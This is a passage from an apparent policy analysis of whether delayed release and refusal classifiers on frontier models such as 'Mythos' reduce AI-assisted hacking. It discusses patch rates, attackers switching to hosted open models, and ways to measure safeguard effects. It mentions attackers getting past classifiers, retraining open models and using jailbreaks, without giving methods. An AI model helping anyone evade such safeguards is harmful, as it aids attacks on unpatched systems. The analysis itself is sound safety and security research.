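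The length of the delay then matters a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every three months. After two months 63 per cent of the flaws would be left, and after six months 25 per cent. Attackers using an open model that arrives six months late would have far fewer flaws to exploit than if an identical model had arrived after two.

Defenders are fixing many flaws. In early November, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month, and that major companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. This is consistent with the increase in attacks that the NCSC described three weeks later, because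 those attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses.

This would happen if the delay were working, but also if attackers were doing so well with old weaknesses that they didn't need new ones. The NCSC believes that standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen, which suggests that many victims don't install the patches already available to them.

Human review also limits how fast defenders can check their code. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes a team that ran its code through a chain of six AI agents, each challenging the previous one's findings. A team member still checked every line and dealt with the false alarms by hand. A lead of a few months may not be enough for defenders if they have to check every flaw while attackers need only one.

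Reduced versions may also deter unskilled people. Mishcon de Reya says Anthropic found evidence that AI lets attackers with little skill work at the level of far more capable ones. Unskilled attackers have the most to gain from a model like Mythos and are the least able to retrain an open model or get past a classifier, so some of them probably give up when a model refuses.

How many attackers switch to other models depends on how easy the alternatives are to use. K3.1 Pro is far too large to run on a home computer, but other companies can host an open model and sell access to it, so attackers don't need to own the hardware. Frameworks such as Artex then supply much of the skill they lack. These frameworks are noisy for now, so the attacks are fairly easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that later ones may not be.

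All of this concerns hacking, and AISI cautions against applying its estimate of the lag to other abilities. The argument that delay helps is weaker for biological weapons, because a software update can't fix people's vulnerability to a new pathogen. A few months' delay would help only if governments used it for something like vaccines or better screening of DNA orders. But a would-be bioterrorist also needs materials and laboratory skill, so more of the people a model refuses to help might give up.

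### How to measure it

Investigators rarely know whether an attacker used a model, or which one. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a case in which the security company could tell that the attackers had used AI only because they had left their development tools on a device it could examine. In many incidents, AI assistance leaves no sign in the records. Researchers therefore can't determine s or b from attack counts alone.

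Changes in the limits offer a better test. If Anthropic tightened its classifiers for a randomly chosen group of accounts, it could see how many people stopped asking, how many rephrased their requests and how many left. Those who left might have given up or switched to another model, so the companies that host open models would have to check for similar requests soon afterwards. Sharing that information would raise difficult privacy questions, but even daily totals would be useful. The June outage can't serve as such an experiment because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days.

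A government institute could estimate e by testing each new open model and the full closed versions on the same tasks, with the same budget. It would need to publish both the share of complete attacks and the average scores, because the July results for K3 differed so much between the two.

Glasswing's unpublished findings could show whether the delay protects users. Each time a strong open model appears, testers could run it on unpatched versions of the software in which Mythos found flaws. The open model would find some of the same flaws. The share of those that users had already patched on their own machines would be a direct estimate of the protection the head start provided.

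Prices on the illegal market could provide another measure. If resold access to a vetted Mythos account costs much more than resold access to Fable, attackers must think that the restricted ability is worth having and that they can't get it from an open model or a jailbreak. If the prices are about the same, either those substitutes are good enough or the buyers never wanted that ability.
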